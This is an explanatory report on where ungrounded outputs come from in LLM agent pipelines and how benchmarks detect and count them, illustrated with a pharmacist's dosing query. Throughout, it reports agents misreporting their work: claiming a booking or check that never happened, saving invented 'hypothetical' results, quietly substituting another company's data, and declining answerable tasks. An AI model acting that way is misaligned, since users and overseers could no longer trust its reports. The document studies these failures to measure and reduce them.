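# Sources of error in LLM agent pipelines: prompts, scaffolding and model capability

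## Agent pipelines and ungrounded outputs

In an agent pipeline, software runs a large language model through a series of steps to complete a task. The software gives the model instructions and tools such as web search, and adds the tools' results to the text the model reads. Companies use these pipelines for programming, customer support and research. Sometimes a pipeline produces a statement that nothing the model read or learned supports, and it usually reads just like the correct statements around it. This is often called hallucination, but people use that word for several different things, so "ungrounded output" is more exact. The source of such a statement is often hard to find because the instructions, documents, software and model all contribute to every sentence the pipeline produces.

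### How a pipeline works

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a search on its own. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, does those things. It also determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records and when the run may stop.

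In an invented example, a pharmacist asks an assistant what dose of a certain antibiotic the national guideline recommends for adults with severe kidney disease. Failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level. The guideline's ordinary dose is 500 mg twice a day, but a table near the end gives 250 mg once a day for severe kidney disease.

The scaffold first assembles the input from the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the pharmacist's question, in that order. The model then writes a short plan, followed by a tool call. A tool call is only text in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and, here, the words to search for. No search happens until the scaffold recognises the format and runs it. The scaffold then adds the results to the end of the input, which completes one loop.

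In the next loop, the model reads the instructions, the question, its own plan and the search results, and writes a call to open the guideline. The scaffold fetches the document and appends it to this text. The model then saves a draft answer with a note-taking tool and runs one more search to check the citation. The search confirms that the guideline exists and covers the right drug. Finally, the model writes a message with no tool call. The scaffold treats that as the end of the run and passes the message to the pharmacist.

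*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Before the user's request, Codex inserts its base instructions, the tool definitions, a note on which files the agent may change, any instructions from the user's settings, and the agent's working folder. The model may therefore receive pages of text besides the request itself. Each new input repeats the whole previous one and adds the latest tool result at the end.

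Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the input with a shorter list of items that stands in for the original once the conversation passes a set length. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) likewise checks the length after each tool result and compacts the text if it is too long. The model then works from the shorter version, so if compaction dropped a dosing table, for example, the model cannot read that table in its next call.

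Many sources write "harness" where others write "scaffold". Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before the model runs, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that then executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason to drop this distinction: the software keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms. A wrong answer from an agent is not by itself evidence against the model because, as the same article notes, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

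The term "prompt" is more confusing. Bolin uses it for the entire input, including tool results, which hides the difference between a fault in the instructions, such as demanding a number, and a fault in a document, such as lacking that number. It is clearer to use "prompt" only for the instructions, whether the user or the scaffold wrote them, and "context" for everything in the model's input at a given moment.

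The full record of a run is its trace, also called a transcript or trajectory. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the trace into units, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation. In the pharmacist's case, the first unit would hold the plan, the search call and the list of results. A trace can contain false statements about the run itself. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the real test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

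### What counts as ungrounded

Suppose the assistant writes in its final message, "The guideline recommends 250 mg twice a day for adults with severe kidney disease," and links to the right guideline. The table gives 250 mg *once* a day, so the pharmacist has received a figure that is double the recommended daily dose, with a citation that looks sound.

An output is ungrounded if neither the material in the context nor the model's reliable knowledge supports it. This follows Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of long conversations on subjects that include medical guidelines. They point out that a model may cite an apt source and still make up the details, which is what has happened here. (Researchers count this separately from a citation to a source that does not exist.)

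The half of the definition about the model's knowledge is harder to apply than the half about the context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an answer inconsistent with the training data. Fan and colleagues accept the idea but doubt that anyone can check it directly. An answer that conflicts with Wikipedia may still agree with another document in the training data. The sentence about the guideline is easier to check because it makes a claim about a particular document that anyone can open.

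Whether an output is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. If the model had never seen the table and had guessed 250 mg once a day, the sentence would be true but ungrounded. If the online guideline misprinted "once" as "twice" and the assistant copied it faithfully, the sentence would be grounded but false, and the guideline's publisher would need to correct the error.

Bang and colleagues illustrate both cases with the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. They do not count this as a hallucination because the answer, though out of date, agrees with the training data. In the second, a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars. When asked where the games took place according to the document, it answers Paris. They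 count this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the document, even though it is true. Fan and colleagues are warier of such tests. They argue that whether a model keeps to a text when told to depends heavily on how well it follows instructions, so a failure may reveal little about its tendency to make things up.

Two other faults can put a wrong number in the answer. One is a reasoning error, as when the model correctly reads the dose per kilogram of body weight from the table but then multiplies wrongly. The other is a failed search, as when the search finds only the guideline for children and the model accurately reports its figure. Fan and colleagues distinguish both from hallucination, arguing that they involve different abilities. A failed search can still lead to an ungrounded output if the model invents the missing number.

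The model could also abstain, which means declining to answer or telling the user that the information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, treats it as a spectrum from a plain "I don't know" to replies that both abstain and answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply that points out a problem in the question, but not one that answers without any caveat. As Bang and colleagues note, abstention prevents a hallucination without adding any knowledge. The pharmacist would still lack a dose, but would know to look for it.

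### Where authors draw the line

Only some definitions of hallucination use groundedness as the test. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not. As models began to answer questions without a source, it came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. In the paper's example of the resulting confusion, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not.

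They propose stating a reference (a document, a database, the current state of a web page), which parts of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They then define a hallucination as any claim that is false according to that reference. If an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", it has hallucinated the button. If it represents the page correctly but picks a poor action, they call that a planning error.

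Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. A wrong answer that admits doubt at least gives the reader a cue to check it. If the assistant had written that it could not find the table but the dose was probably 250 mg twice a day, they would classify the reply as expressed uncertainty. *Know Your Limits* would call it partial abstention, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues would exclude it from their framework unless the model gave a definite probability.

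Other definitions of hallucination made for agents are much broader. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes actions that conflict with the instructions, the history of the run or what the agent can currently observe, such as repeating a finished step. *AgentHallu* starts from a plausible but wrong final answer and counts the faulty step behind it, including badly worded searches, wrong arithmetic and missing tool calls. The broadest definition is in the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which includes fictitious or erroneous operations anywhere in an agent's reasoning, actions, perception, memory or communication. This covers most of what can go wrong in a pipeline, so the term no longer helps much to distinguish one fault from another.

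Four of these tests sort variants of the pharmacist's answer quite differently:

| The assistant's answer | Lacks support in context or knowledge | False against a stated reference | Confident and wrong | Faulty step behind a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, from a guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right figure, from a lucky guess | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misprint, copied faithfully | No | Depends on the reference | Yes | Yes |
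| Wrong multiplication from the right table | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the plain wrong guess counts under all four.

### One wrong sentence, several origins

The sentence about 250 mg twice a day could have come from at least four places, and the pharmacist could not tell which from its wording.

- **The prompt.** The model opens the main text of the guideline, which refers to a separate appendix for kidney patients. The standing instructions require every answer to contain a dose in milligrams and leave no way to report that one is missing. The model supplies a number.
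- **The search.** The search tool returns only a summary page, which advises doctors to reduce the dose in severe kidney disease but gives no figure. Halving each dose and keeping the schedule is a natural guess.
- **The scaffold.** The search finds the full guideline, but the scaffold cuts every document at a fixed length, and the table lies beyond the cut.
- **The model.** The whole table is in the context, and the prompt allows "not stated" as an answer. The model writes 250 mg twice a day anyway, perhaps because similar drugs often have that dose.

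The trace would distinguish some of these causes. It might show that the document was cut off before the table, or that the model had the table and did not use it. But the list assigns each run a single cause, and most real failures have more than one.

Suppose instead that the search returned the summary page and the prompt required a number. This model would have copied the right figure if the full guideline had been in the context, whether or not the prompt required a number. It would have abstained if it had the summary page and the prompt allowed "not stated". The wrong sentence therefore appears only when both conditions hold. The choice of model is a third condition, because a different model might have abstained even when the prompt required a number.

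Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes of this kind. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. The light goes out if any one is removed, so each accounts for 100% of the effect, and the five shares add up to 500%. By the same reasoning, the pharmacist's error can't be divided into 60% prompt and 40% search. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* adds that different combinations of causes can produce the same result. Here, the scaffold's cut could have led to the error even if the search had not contributed.

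*AgentHallu* offers a convention for deciding which step in an agent's run is responsible for an error. A step is responsible if correcting it, and then running the rest of the task from there, would have led to the right answer. If several steps qualify, the earliest is held responsible. In the pharmacist's case, that is the search. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it covers only steps. A standing instruction is in place before the first step, so the rule can't identify it as responsible, even when changing it would have prevented the error.

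In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is always one right answer about which step caused a failure. They argue that the step an analyst blames depends on what the analyst thinks a correct run would have looked like. For example, an analyst who believes a medical assistant must always open the full guideline will blame the search. An analyst who accepts a summary page, provided the assistant admits what the page lacks, will blame the step where the assistant wrote a number that wasn't on the page.

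Rerunning the pipeline with one part changed can show which conditions were necessary for the error, but it cannot settle the disagreement about what the assistant should have done. The possible repairs also differ, since changing the prompt would have given the pharmacist an honest answer of "not stated", while fixing the search would have produced the dose.

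## How unsupported outputs are detected and counted

Someone has to notice an unsupported statement before anyone can trace its cause. The pharmacist could notice one by comparing a single sentence with a single table. A benchmark can involve thousands of sentences, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, make the comparisons. The hallucination rate depends on how the judge works and which denominator the researchers use.

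### Checking one claim at a time

Fan and colleagues built a judge of this kind for HALLUHARD. They tell the tested model to cite a source in the text for each factual claim, which gives the judge something definite to look up. Suppose the judge receives the assistant's sentence about 250 mg twice a day, with its link. The check has four steps:

1. A model extracts single claims from the answer, each with its cited source and what the answer attributes to that source. It skips sources that the answer only lists, and it skips expressions of uncertainty.
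2. A model writes a search query, receives five candidate sources and decides whether they are enough to settle the claim. If not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times.
3. The software downloads the full text of the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search. It splits the text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
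4. The judge gives one verdict on whether the source exists as cited and another on whether it supports the claim. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web for itself.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either a reference check or a content check. It fails the reference check if the cited source does not exist or nobody can identify it. It fails the content check if the source exists but does not support what the answer attributes to it. For example, if an answer cites a real guideline but misstates how often to take a drug that the guideline's table lists as 250 mg once a day, the claim passes the reference check and fails the content check.

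Content failures are easy to miss. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and writes that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and correctly cited, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

For legal claims, the judge fails a reference with a wrong year or page number, even if the court case is real, and counts partial support for the content as no support. When the reference fails, the judge automatically fails the content too. The two failure rates therefore overlap, and some failures counted under "content" are really citations to sources that the judge could not match. If a website blocks the judge, however, the claim does not count as hallucinated, so an invented detail attributed to a paywalled article could go uncounted.

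Fan and colleagues judge each programming response as a whole, because it may define a function in one place and call it in another. A web search for the call alone would wrongly suggest that the function doesn't exist. The judge checks for invented packages, faulty installation commands and invented functions, and flags the response if it finds any.

Many earlier studies used a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). It also splits an answer into claims and searches for each one, but it always runs five searches and reads only the short snippets on the results page. Evidence in a table or footnote rarely appears in a snippet. In one case, SAFE rejected a particle physics claim that cited a long review article, because the snippets showed only that the review covered the general subject. The HALLUHARD judge opened the review and found the supporting discussion. According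 to Fan and colleagues, this lack of text explains about half of the content verdicts that SAFE got wrong and their judge got right. The rest came from differences in how strictly the two checkers interpreted a claim's wording.

### How reliable the judge is

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check just over 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each pair of verdicts agreed. In the last three rows, "Students" means the consensus of the two.

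| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The 97.0% measures the judge's agreement with a consensus, while the 93.5% measures agreement between two individuals, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. On content, the judge leads SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. If the 120 claims were independent, the margin of error on 87.9% would be about six percentage points either way. They came from only ten answers, all on research questions, so the true margin is probably wider.

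In a second check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts. These rates are close to the first result, but the annotator was reviewing the judge's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement.

Some disagreements were about trivial details. The judge rejected one reference that a student accepted, because the citation gave the last page as 644 and the article ran to 645. In the legal sample, the most common cause of a wrong reference verdict was a search that returned too little evidence. The judge is a small pipeline too, and it can lose a document or a passage just as the pharmacist's assistant can. Most disagreements about content were over how closely a claim must follow its source. The two students also disagreed with each other about this, so part of the gap comes from an unsettled standard, which better software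 would not fix.

A judge's error rate of around 12% matters much more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 12% of sound claims and wrongly passes 12% of unsupported ones. If 30% of a model's claims are unsupported, which is about the lowest average rate on HALLUHARD, the judge will flag about 35%. If only 5% are unsupported, it will flag about 16%, and most of those will be sound. For a better model with a true rate of 2%, it would still flag about 14%. So a judge that can compare weak models on hard questions may be nearly useless for comparing strong models on easier ones.

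The reasons for using such judges anyway are mostly practical. The students took around ten hours to do their work. At that pace, the 1,500 claims that HALLUHARD may check for one model in one subject would take about 125 hours.

### Per claim, per response or per task

After a judge marks the claims, HALLUHARD divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims the judge could extract and verify. For programming, it divides the number of flagged responses by the total number of responses.

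An error rate can change several times over depending on whether it is measured per claim or per response. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a secondhand account of OpenAI's tests, reports that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. Both figures can be true because a response contains many claims. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a response with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with fifty has about a 40% chance.

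The denominator can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two assistants each answer the same ten questions:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in total | 200 | 40 |
| Unsupported claims, each in a different answer | 6 | 2 |
| Rate per claim | 3% | 5% |
| Rate per answer | 60% | 20% |
| Supported claims | 194 | 38 |

The assistant with short answers looks worse per claim but much better per answer, partly because it said less. If it also dropped its two riskiest claims, both rates would fall to zero, but the user would have learned nothing new.

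Fan and colleagues limit this problem by sampling five claims from each response, so a response with forty claims counts no more than one with five. But a model that keeps to safe claims still has an advantage, because the sample comes only from what it wrote. Some responses also contain fewer than five claims. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 produced 1,267 claims out of a possible 1,500 with its reasoning switched off, compared with 1,477 at its highest reasoning setting.

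Length can instead raise a score when graders give points for what an answer includes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, notes that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

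The denominator also needs to include refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that answers 79% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly therefore has a hallucination rate of about 57% (12/21).

For an agent that produces a finished document, the natural unit to count is often the whole task. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, scores this way in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about a fictional $458 million takeover. The agent has to read eight important contracts and other files, find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. It must meet all 57 criteria to pass,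 because Harvey gives no partial credit. An agent with a 96% chance of meeting each criterion independently would pass such a task only about 10% of the time.

### Grading the result and grading the work

All of these methods grade what the agent delivers, so they can miss a fault in how the agent arrived at it. For example, the HALLUHARD judge would pass a lucky guess of 250 mg once a day, because the guideline exists and gives that dose. The judge doesn't check whether the model used the guideline.

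Fan and colleagues treat a match between a claim and its source as evidence that the model used that source. This is a reasonable inference for a long quotation, which is very unlikely to match by chance. It is much weaker for a dose, because only a few values are plausible and the model could guess the right one. A grader would need the trace to detect a lucky guess, since it would show whether the source table was in the context before the model wrote the figure. Even if it was, the model might have produced the figure without using the table.

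Astra's system card describes two OpenAI tests for unsupported outputs. In the first, a simple evaluation, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. It then counts how often the final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. The second test measures how often a model makes false reports in programming tasks, such as claiming to have checked something it never checked. Sol's rate was more than four times Astra's. OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The tests catch ungrounded outputs that a comparison with published sources would miss, because the false statements are about the run itself.

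Grading an agent's steps depends on what the grader thinks a correct run looks like, as does assigning blame for a failure. A grader who expects a particular sequence of searches might mark down an agent that found the right dose another way. Checking the result instead avoids that problem and usually takes less effort.

A result can also satisfy every criterion and still contain something invented, because criteria mostly list what a good document should include. For example, a memo might identify all nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the takeover files but also mention a termination fee that appears in none of the contracts. The memo would still pass unless a criterion covered that fee.

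Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* closes this gap for 120 private legal tasks. Three models from different companies act as judges and compare each document with the files the agent received. If they find a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero, however many criteria the document met. Minor errors don't affect the score. The benchmark averages the judges' verdicts on the criteria, though averaging would not remove a mistake that all three tend to make. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favoured their own companies' models.

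The results show that the criteria are a poor measure of invention. Among the fifteen configurations at the top of the leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria, 96.0%, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and its final score was 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting scored slightly lower, 8.1%, for a different reason. It averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task but met fewer of the criteria, 90.5%. A law firm choosing between them would want to know that Muse Spark tends to add things and Astra tends to leave things out, which the final score doesn't show.

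### The revised figure for GPT-6 Astra

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, as OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Astra show. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement from 3 September. Early that afternoon, the page listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%. They were back at 4.2% and 12.2% when Forlini's article appeared in *Fortune* the next evening, and the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, still gave those figures on 10 September.

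An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate. This doesn't explain why the hallucination rate fell and then returned to its old value. Variation of a few points also matters for a rate this low, because a change of 2.2 points cut it by half. If the test had 500 items, the number of errors would have fallen from 21 to 10, but the real number of items is unknown. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give it and has "barely any details about the evaluation".

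OpenAI calls the test an "internal hallucination benchmark" in the announcement but does not define it. Elsewhere on the page, it describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is also about three, so this may be the same test. If so, the 4.2% refers to false statements about what the model can do and is little evidence of whether it would get a dose right.

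The system card has a separate and better-described test of factual errors. It uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake, and measures how often responses contain any error and how often they repeat the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. This choice may also favor Astra if some of the reported mistakes were Sol's. The test would then include questions selected because Sol got them wrong, and a new model would tend to do better on those even if it were no more accurate overall.

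## Errors that begin in the instructions

A prompt that leaves out something the task needs can lead to an unsupported statement. Suppose the pharmacist asks, "What dose should my patient take?" without mentioning the patient's kidneys. The assistant opens the guideline and replies, "Your patient should take 500 mg twice a day." That is the ordinary dose, but nothing in the context shows that this patient's kidneys work normally. The pharmacist could add "an adult with severe kidney disease" to the question. The company running the assistant can't rely on pharmacists to include such details, so it could add a standing instruction: "If the dose depends on a fact about the patient that the question does not give, ask for it first."

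A required format with no room for "not found" can force the assistant to guess, as in the earlier case where the summary page gave no figure. The faulty instruction might read: "Reply with the dose in milligrams and the number of doses a day, and nothing else." A repaired version would add: "If no document you opened gives the dose for this patient, reply 'not stated' and list the documents." The pharmacist could then see from the list whether the assistant had opened the full guideline.

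A question can also presuppose something false. If the pharmacist asks how this year's revision changed the dose, and there was no revision, any direct answer will be made up. Conflicting instructions are harder to spot in advance. The model can follow both "use only the guideline" and "always give the pharmacist a dose" until the guideline lacks the dose, and then it has to break one of them. Demands for brevity make these problems worse because a one-line limit that allows "250 mg" may not leave room to explain that the revision doesn't exist.

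### How models fill the gaps

An omission in the prompt does not always lead to an ungrounded output. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that ask and wait, those that proceed while asking, and those that proceed on assumptions. It also distinguishes assumptions that the agent flags from those it treats as established. "Assuming normal kidney function, 500 mg twice a day" flags its assumption, so the pharmacist could correct it at once.

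Agents can also err by asking for clarification they don't need. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and rates each one by how much the outcome depends on it and how easily the agent could guess it. An agent loses marks for failing to ask about a critical detail it couldn't guess, and for asking about something it could have found by looking.

How a run fails depends partly on what the instructions leave out. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents without a clear goal most often failed to take the final action, while agents without a stated constraint most often exposed sensitive data. On one task, 49 of 60 runs with a missing constraint finished the job but broke the unstated rule, and none succeeded. These failures are more worrying than unfinished runs because the work looks complete.

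Models often meet requirements that the prompt omits. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They then wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time, though on average omission reduced accuracy by 22.6%. Models guessed formatting requirements more often (70.7%) than conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in some cases, such as a reduced dose for kidney patients.

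These correct guesses are also fragile. When the researchers moved a prompt to a newer version of the same model, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. But stating everything has a cost too. Accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the researchers put more of them into one prompt. (The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3, all now old, and the smaller ones struggled most with long lists.)

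### Guessed tables and substituted companies

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) has the most detailed record of such guesses in agents, based on 900 traces that Roig analysed by hand. Three models, IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each did ten office tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases. For each model and task, Roig picked 30 runs at random from about 240. He first tried using AI models to analyse the traces, but their plausible-sounding findings often turned out to be unfounded when checked.

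One task required a figure from a database with four tables, which the prompt didn't describe. The agent had a tool for listing the tables and columns, but Granite usually skipped it and queried a table called "orders", when the real name was "enterprise_orders". After the error message, it sometimes looked up the structure and sometimes kept guessing column names. In other runs it left out the condition about the customer's region and counted orders from all regions. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs.

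A wrong table name produces an error message, but a wrong search value may not. In a harder version with six questions, Granite searched for the region "SW" without checking how the database recorded regions. The query matched nothing and returned zero, which Granite accepted as the answer. A user would have no reason to doubt that zero, since some of the correct answers were also zero.

Some versions of the six-question task named a company that wasn't in the database. DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes detected this and substituted figures from a company with a similar name. DeepSeek's working often included the substitution, but someone who opened only the answer file could miss it.

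Roig reports a simple repair, an extra instruction that told the model to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. DeepSeek's average success rose from 53% to 87.5%. Because the instruction changed two things at once, the gain can't be credited solely to letting the model report a missing company. Zero is also a poor code for "missing" because it makes an absent company look like one with no orders. A separate value such as "not in database" would distinguish the two cases.

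The files these tasks required had no field for reporting a failure. In one spreadsheet run, Maverick couldn't fix its code, wrote that it would "proceed with a hypothetical example", and saved made-up results of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5. Granite made the opposite mistake in four runs of another task. It wrote "null" and explained that a necessary table was missing, although the database had everything needed to answer. So a prompt that makes abstention easier should be tested on answerable questions as well.

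None of the three models used extended reasoning, and all are well behind current ones, so Roig's counts are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail. But other researchers have since described the same habits. *ACCORD* (2026) found agents that located a note or record, didn't read it, and wrote code for the format they assumed it had. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, agents in weaker runs submitted incomplete applications when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

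### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave out a detail and supply it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. In one example, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

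Each of 15 models received the instructions in three forms: the original text, the same instructions split into pieces but sent in a single message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. In the third form, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran every combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

When models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording had done little harm. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time, even though the model could then make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

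Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers compared each model's better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). The better runs scored 16% lower than with the full instruction, while the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on their own earlier answers. In the snowball problem, a model that answers before the melting is mentioned will say three hours. To reach the correct answer of five hours, it has to abandon its first calculation.

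A strict length limit can leave no room for a correction. However, longer replies also tended to contain more assumptions, and a model with unlimited space may invent details that nobody asked for.

Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% when the pieces arrived separately. It scored 65.3% when each new message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6% when a final message restated everything.

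Retests on newer models give different estimates of how much has changed. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the pieces in a more logical order, but GPT-5.2 still fell from about 91% with full instructions to 48.5% across four tasks.

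*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports much smaller losses. When users held back two details and supplied them later, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on arithmetic, from 80% to 76% on database queries, and from 65% to 46% on web research. Withholding two details is a milder test than splitting an instruction into as many pieces as possible, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. The web research result matters most for agents, because an agent that starts searching on a wrong assumption fills its context with irrelevant material.

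All these studies count wrong final answers, some of which are unrelated to invented details, so the studies are indirect evidence about ungrounded outputs.

### What a change of wording does

Early studies suggested that models were sensitive to almost any change in a prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that trivial formatting changes could shift the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. When Laban and colleagues turned an instruction into a list of reworded pieces, the stronger models' performance fell very little, while three of the weaker ones lost 8% to 14%. Wording still matters more for requirements the prompt doesn't state. Yang and colleagues found that results for these varied more than twice as much between prompts as results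 for stated requirements.

For agents, the best-controlled evidence comes from Weinberger and Hozez (2026), *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*. They gave seven models 24 programming tasks in two scaffolds, with 18 versions of the user's instruction. The nine main versions kept the goal, acceptance criteria and test command word for word and differed only in their advice on how to work. They judged success using tests the agent couldn't see. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and compared prompts only within the same task, model and scaffold, across 4,644 valid runs.

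An instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied the models' reasoning text by 2.4 to 7.4, and asking for deep thought multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.2. Demands for certainty led agents to recheck things they had already settled, and one agent reran a passing set of tests six times. Repeating the task made the prompt longer but had almost no effect on the amount of reasoning, so prompt length didn't cause these increases.

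The effects on success were small or absent. Agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the request for several approaches. Success this high leaves almost no room for improvement, so the experiment can detect waste more easily than benefit. Comparing approaches would be most likely to help on tasks where the choice of overall design matters, and the experiment included few of these.

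Misleading hints about how the code was organised typically added one unsupported assumption to a model's reasoning and led it to do 4.2 times as much reasoning before its first edit. Runs with more unsupported assumptions succeeded slightly less often (correlation −0.19), but the evidence that the hints themselves reduced success is mixed.

The other result is that an instruction to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no harm on clearly specified tasks but may have done some on an ambiguous one. On that task, agents with the instruction failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't read a requirements file in the project, while agents with the plain prompt failed in none of five. This is only weak evidence, since even if the wording had no effect, three failures among ten runs would all fall in one group about one time in six. The researchers advise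 pairing any request for efficiency with an instruction to check the available evidence, which is easy to do.

### Whether such errors are "only prompting"

An error that a better prompt removes can still have other causes. In Roig's database task, Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs with the original prompt, while DeepSeek succeeded in all 30. The original prompt didn't tell the model to start with the tool that lists the tables, and Granite tended to guess. When the prompt included that instruction, Granite also succeeded in all 30 runs. Either a different prompt or a different model would therefore have prevented Granite's errors.

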